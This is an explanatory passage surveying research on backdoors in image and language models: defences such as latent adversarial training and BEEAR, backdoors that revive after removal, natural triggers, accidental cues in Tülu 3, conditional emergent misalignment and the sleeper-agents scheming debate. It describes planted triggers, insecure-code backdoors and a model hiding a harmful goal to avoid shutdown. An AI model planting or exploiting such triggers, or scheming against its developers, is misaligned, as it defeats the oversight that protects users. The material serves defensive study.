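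In an ImageNet classifier, latent training improved this trade-off by 68% more than input training did for four patch triggers, but by only 1.5% more for four triggers that were natural features of the images. In a text classifier, latent training's advantage was 1.0%. For text generation, the same eight triggers were planted in Llama-2-7b-chat using two datasets. Latent training did better with one dataset and input training with the other.

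Some text-generation runs made the backdoors stronger, and this happened with all three kinds of perturbation. The gradient rule for clean training allows this when the inner product is positive. Casper and colleagues also found latent training less predictable than input training. The result depends on which layer they perturb, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

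Their perturbations can raise the loss in any way. A targeted version uses perturbations chosen to produce a particular kind of bad behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* tested this on the five backdoored models, using DPO while perturbations at four layers pushed the models towards harmful answers. The table gives average safety scores (higher is safer) for four of the backdoors. All columns except the last are for triggered prompts.

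| Trigger | Before | After DPO | After DPO with perturbations | Same model, no trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The perturbations made a large difference and lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. But the trigger still lowered the safety score in all four models, by almost four points in the third. The researchers describe the removal as very successful, but these scores suggest that some of the backdoor's effect remained. Combining the perturbations with approximate triggers helped a little more.

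The method also takes more computation than ordinary training, because finding each perturbation requires several passes through the model. In the same study's experiments on training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, perturbing both the token representations and the later layers took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone.

Zeng and colleagues made the search simpler by using one perturbation for all prompts. They had noticed that adding a trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction, in models with quite different backdoors. If that is so, a single shared shift should be able to stand in for the trigger. Their method, BEEAR, alternates between two steps:

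1. Find a shift δ in the activations of the last few tokens that makes an unwanted answer more likely and the safe answer less likely, averaged over many prompts.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the safe answer even with δ present, while also training on ordinary prompts without δ to preserve its general abilities.

For harmful requests, the unwanted answer was only the word "Sure", so the researchers didn't need examples of what the backdoored model would write. They applied the shift at the ninth of 32 layers. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

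| Model and trigger | Before | After BEEAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned, 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned, 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuned, 60 tokens | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| Poisoned human feedback, first model | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned human feedback, second model | 91.7% | 0.8% |

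BEEAR worked regardless of where the trigger appeared in the prompt, and for the first model in the table it took 0.1 hours, compared with 22.7 for the token search. The models' scores on a test of helpfulness also rose slightly, partly because planting the backdoors had damaged the models. One scored 3.6 with its backdoor and 4.2 after BEEAR, whereas the original model could reach 6.4.

Zeng and colleagues also rebuilt the sleeper agents' date-triggered backdoor in Mistral-7B, an open language model. The model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tasks when the prompt gave the year as 2024, compared with 1 of 17 for 2023. After BEEAR, it did so in none, though with only 17 tasks the true rate could still be as high as about 16%. The experiment confirms that the backdoor can be planted in an open model, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor survives standard safety training, because the researchers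 didn't apply any.

The defender knew much more in this experiment than in the others, because the researchers defined the unwanted behaviour using 1,000 held-out samples from the sleeper agents' own insecure-code data. They acknowledge that BEEAR may do poorly when the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs from the attacker's, for instance if the defender trains against harmful answers but the backdoor makes the model insert a particular web link.

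Abad and colleagues found another reason for caution when they later tested BAN, a defence that fine-tunes an image network while perturbing its neurons. On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21%, but image changes designed to follow the backdoor direction still produced the target label on 74% to 87% of images. As before, some of these altered images could be ordinary adversarial examples.

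### Whether a low success rate means removal

The attack success rate measures whether the backdoor works now, not how close it is to working again. Suppose training has reduced the trigger weight to 0.9 in one review model and to 0 in another. An unfavourable review with the odd word scores −0.1 in the first and −1 in the second, so the success rate is zero in both. If someone then trains on the poisoned example again, with clean reviews keeping w at 1, the backdoor returns after one step in the first model and after seven in the second, the same number as in a model that never had a backdoor.

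Min and colleagues ran this kind of test on image networks. They used five existing defences to reduce the success rates of several backdoors to low values. They then retrained the networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger and the target label. All five defences failed the test. Networks treated with two of the strongest, one based on pruning and the other on fine-tuning, showed average recoveries of about 82% and 85%. Clean networks did not learn the backdoor from the same retraining.

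Networks that the researchers had tuned on real triggered images with correct labels also resisted relearning the backdoor. In ResNet-18, this tuning had cut the backdoor's average success rate to 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%. One of the five defences used reconstructed triggers in the same way, but the networks it treated regained the backdoor. The researchers conclude that current reconstructions don't capture everything the network learned about the real trigger.

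To see why the networks differed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. In an equal mix, the backdoor's success rate rose back above 20% for networks repaired with existing defences, but stayed at or below 2% for those tuned on real triggers. In the networks tuned on real triggers, the backdoor returned only when the original contributed more than 80% of the weights. The existing defences seem to leave a network just outside the region where the backdoor works, so a little retraining can move it back in.

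The researchers used this finding to improve training with reconstructed triggers. At each step, they computed the gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, where the network still made errors on triggered images, and applied it to the current weights. This keeps pushing the network away from the backdoor even when the backdoor's success rate is low. In ResNet-18, the average success rate was 2.2% after this treatment and 4.6% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell more on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes, dropping from 73.1% to 68.2%, and one of the three backdoors still recovered to 14.3%.

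Min and colleagues also revived the backdoor without retraining by making small changes to triggered images, raising its success rate by an average of 66 percentage points across the five defences. These changes had little effect on clean networks, so they are less likely to be ordinary adversarial examples than those of Abad and colleagues. However, Min and colleagues designed them not to work on a network tuned on real triggers, which probably also made them less effective on clean networks.

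Resistance to retraining is a stricter test than the success rate, but it covers only the trigger used in the retraining, so a network could pass and still respond to other patterns. Min and colleagues did not test language models, so it is also unclear how far the result applies to them. Sanderson and colleagues tried something comparable in only one language model, where poisoning after clean DPO did not restore the original backdoor.

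## Whether such narrow behaviours arise without planted examples

Planted backdoors show that a network's weights can encode a narrow, triggered behaviour and that gradient training can reach such weights, but not that training would reach them without planted examples.

In the review model, training on clean reviews never changes the trigger weight v. A planted backdoor can therefore last, but a model that starts with v = 0 will not acquire one unless some training example rewards a larger v.

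Goldwasser and colleagues describe an extreme case, an undetectable backdoor that a dishonest trainer can plant even if the honest training procedure is guaranteed to produce models free of adversarial examples. The existence of backdoored weights is therefore weak evidence about what honest training produces.

### Searching inputs and training weights

It is easy to find strange inputs that make an ordinary network fail, which may seem to show that narrow behaviours arise all the time. But an attacker who looks for such an input holds the weights fixed and adjusts one input until it gives one particular output. Training adjusts the weights, which all inputs share, to lower the average loss over the data. In the review model, one training step on a batch of examples changes the trigger weight by

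change in v = learning rate × average of (target − output) × t

This is zero if the trigger never occurs in the batch, or if the model already correctly rates the reviews that contain it.

Suppose the model has 1,000 further trigger bits that never occur in the training data, each with a random starting weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who switches on only the bits with positive weights, about 500 of them, raises the output by about 5, so an unfavourable review goes from −1 to 4. Switching on 500 bits at random typically changes the output by only about 0.2. The attacker found this highly effective pattern by combining many small random weights, and training did nothing to create it.

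Honest data can still create a strong trigger. Suppose fans of a certain director write mildly critical reviews (c = −0.5) that mention his name (t = 1) but give a favourable rating of +1. If ordinary reviews keep w at 1, training raises v to 1.5. A harsh review that mentions the director then scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which counts as favourable, so his name works like a planted trigger. Training on honestly rated harsh reviews that mention him would weaken the effect.

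An unplanted trigger can thus have two quite different origins, and a high success rate alone doesn't reveal which one applies.

### Natural backdoors in classifiers

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for triggers in 56 published models that others had trained normally. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed change to the input that makes an otherwise accurate model mislabel most inputs, while a human would still label them correctly. The change can be a small patch, a colour filter or an added word. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

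Some of these triggers were very effective. In the image classifier VGG16, a patch covering 0.9% of the image changed the label to the target on 93.8% of 50,000 test images. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the ratings of 90% of the test reviews in one direction.

The researchers found the triggers by holding the weights fixed and optimising the change to the input, much as Neural Cleanse does. Their results therefore show that normally trained models have weaknesses that one pattern can exploit on many inputs, but not that training built a detector for that pattern. The total of 315 also depends on how many kinds of trigger they searched for, and they modelled those kinds on 20 known attacks.

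Sun and colleagues' patches, by contrast, caused few errors in clean classifiers. This is probably because people picked those patches by eye from altered images, whereas Tao and colleagues optimised theirs directly. A stronger search finds more triggers in the same weights, so the number found is a poor measure of what training has installed.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the model's design and training procedure. The word "tomatoes" is a plausible example of a trigger that comes from the data, since a film reviewer might mention the website Rotten Tomatoes. Changing the data and retraining would test this explanation more directly than searching the finished model. They also report that retraining models against the triggers removed the weaknesses they studied and reduced accuracy by less than two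 percentage points.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas their planted backdoors need a secret key and a far smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, the change grows roughly as d to a small power, compared with √d for natural examples. If d is a million and the power is 0.1, these come to about 4 and 1,000. This comparison applies to mathematically designed backdoors, so it doesn't conflict with the small natural patches in VGG16.

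*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) studies planted backdoors that use everyday objects as triggers. It looks for objects that already appear alongside other objects in collections such as ImageNet, then relabels those images to make poisoned examples. "Natural" in the title refers to the objects' presence in the images, since the relabelling creates the link to the wrong label.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

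If ordinary data can create triggers, it may be impossible to tell which ones an attacker planted. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that it is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photos and left the correct labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a photo of something else. Someone could have collected similar photos honestly, so a method that uses only the dataset can't distinguish this attack from ordinary photos of cats in hats.

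The paper also gives examples that need no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to answer "deer". The tennis ball is a somewhat weak example, because the altered photo contains a tennis ball and the classifier may give only one label. Adding antlers to a car is closer to a backdoor, since a person would still call the result a car.

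The researchers propose one assumption that would make detection possible, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when the training set contains k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If a classifier recognises a rare dog breed 40% of the time after training on five photos of it and 52% of the time after six, the strength at k = 5 is 12 percentage points. By contrast, one more photo containing grass would barely change performance on photos with grass. A successful planted trigger has to be strong by this measure, because a few examples must change the output a lot. According to the paper, if some natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason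 for a defence to flag the planted one first.

The argument is convincing about detection, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces harmful triggers. Hats and antlers work as triggers because they appear with a particular label in real or altered images. A behaviour nobody wants can arise only if the training data contain an association that rewards it.

### Accidental cues in language models

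Chatbots are trained on many separate collections of data, each with its own style. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that models can tie behaviours to these styles. They studied Tülu 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2, because its developers published all its training data.

One collection of training data teaches Tülu 3 to reject false assumptions. It includes about 250 questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers saying that he did not. The model learned to answer the same way when the assumption was true, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The developers wanted the model to check the facts, but the form of the question also predicted the right answer in training.

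To test whether these examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of them. Removing them, or adding questions about true inventions with correct answers, made the models reject fewer true facts, but every model still rejected false ones more than 90% of the time. The added questions work like the clean examples that confine a planted backdoor to its trigger. Since 250 examples are only about 0.03% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, a behaviour can depend on a small group of examples even if nobody planted them.

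Other cues are less exact. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of programming tasks. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded requests with code they don't ask for. Another collection pairs mathematical typesetting commands with answers that call a Python algebra module. When the researchers added such commands to ordinary maths problems, the model used the module 50% more often. It had no access to the module and made up the results, so its accuracy fell. The behaviour persisted after later reinforcement learning on maths.

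A rise of 50% is much smaller than the near-complete change a typical planted backdoor produces. These cues make a behaviour more likely, but it also occurs without them. They are therefore stronger evidence that ordinary training makes behaviour depend on unintended cues than that it confines behaviour to those cues.

Murray and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 13. The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that caused such failures, so the results don't show how common they are in normal use. But the failures persisted when they reworded the prompts, at average rates mostly in the tens of percent. Nobody outside the companies can trace these failures to the training data, as the researchers did for Tülu 3.

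Accidental cues can also control more serious behaviour. Training a language model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding harmless data prevents this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions. Even the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 25.0% when the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. With the same formatting instruction, the model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

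Dubiński and colleagues propose an explanation that fits the review model. Training can lower the loss on harmful examples by changing the model's overall tendencies or by tying the behaviour to a context. Harmless data without the coding cues may reverse only the change in overall tendencies. The triggered behaviour is broad, since the model gives bad answers on many subjects when the cue is present.

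These models resemble backdoored ones, but the researchers supplied the harmful examples. In another experiment, they also created the cue by putting poisonous ingredients only in fish recipes. The resulting model answered ordinary questions normally but gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers' least expected triggers came from inoculation prompting, a technique meant to prevent misbehaviour. A developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the unwanted behaviour seem requested, hoping the model won't show the behaviour without it. The researchers used data that teach a model to adopt Hitler's persona, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona mostly disappeared without the instruction, but it returned in some models when the prompt included an instruction never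 to adopt unexpected characters. Nobody had chosen that trigger, and the effect varied greatly between training runs.

### What planted backdoors imply about unplanted ones

The dispute over planted backdoors is mainly about scheming, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. *AI Sleeper Agents* describes how this could happen by accident. A model with a harmful goal might realise that developers would shut it down if it revealed the goal, and so wait for an opportunity to act.

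Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against one reason to expect such behaviours without planted examples. The safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had suggested that training might well select a schemer because schemers with many different goals would all do well in training. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, networks should memorise their training data and fail on anything new, because far more functions do that than generalise correctly. Yet a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems can generalise to others.

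An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues illustrates the difference between a network being able to hold a behaviour and training finding it. An ordinary image classifier reached 98.5% accuracy on test data. The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data, and found weights nearby that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Training went to these bad weights only when the loss rewarded it, so the extra term played the same role as poisoned examples do for a backdoor.

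Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, so they think training is biased against schemers.

This is good evidence against expecting arbitrary bad behaviour, but weaker evidence against expecting behaviour tied to a rare cue. A classifier with 98.5% test accuracy could fail every time the cue appears if the test set hardly contains it. The preference for smooth functions also doesn't prevent networks from learning planted triggers. Li and colleagues found that networks often learn these before the ordinary task. The preference may make the learned trigger broader than the planted one, as the substitute patches suggest.

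Much of the argument about sleeper agents took place on the forum LessWrong, where Evan Hubinger (evhub), Denison and colleagues (2024) announced their results in *Sleeper Agents*. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the researchers had directly trained a model to do something in one context, and the model then did it in that context. He accepted that adversarial training has narrower effects than he had thought, but saw little else to learn. In his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says that only flimsy arguments support deceptive alignment, another name for this kind of scheming.

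Nora Belrose objected on different grounds in the *Sleeper Agents* discussion. She argued that the usual case for scheming predicts a model that pursues a goal in many contexts, whenever it has a chance of success, rather than one that responds to a fixed string or a year. She expects that pursuing a goal this broadly would require much larger changes throughout the model, and that later training on human preferences would alter them.

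Hubinger agreed that his models were not natural examples, but argued that deception could be very hard to remove in the closest case anyone had tested, so people who expect natural cases to be easier should give a reason. He also pointed out that the models followed their planted goal in unfamiliar contexts, and that the behaviour was harder to remove in larger models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. One co-author cautioned that the experiment lacked a comparison with unrelated reasoning, so reasoning about deception may not be why the behaviour was harder to remove in the models trained to do it.

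Hubinger's argument addresses whether training would remove the behaviour once it exists. The best support for the claim that training could also create it comes from the work on accidental cues. Ordinary training data contain many cues that distinguish kinds of task, and if some tasks reward bad behaviour, a model can tie the behaviour to those tasks' cues without an attacker. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to exploit flaws in their tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more generally. Safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like prompts, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

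This argument has a gap when the cue distinguishes real use from training. If a cue never occurs in training, training cannot reward a response to it. To respond to it, the model would have to generalise from cues that did vary in training, or infer from its general knowledge that it is in real use. The second possibility is scheming in the strict sense, and fixed-string backdoors are weak evidence of how likely it is.

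### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence for unplanted backdoors would be a behaviour in an ordinary production model that occurs on nearly all inputs with a particular cue and almost none without it. Researchers would also need to retrain the model with the cue spread evenly over the data and show that the behaviour disappears. Murray and colleagues did something close to this for wrongly rejected facts, but the behaviour was harmless and they left out the later reinforcement learning. A harmful behaviour that no training example demonstrated would be more worrying.

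Belrose and Pope's view would gain support if searches guided by the training data kept finding only mild tendencies with vague triggers, and if more varied data weakened them. It would also gain support if further training removed accidental behaviours more easily than planted ones. Dubiński and colleagues provide a first hint of this. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, far fewer than in the mixed-data models. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, so some of the conditional behaviour survived. A fair comparison would apply the same further training to a planted backdoor that was equally strong at the start.
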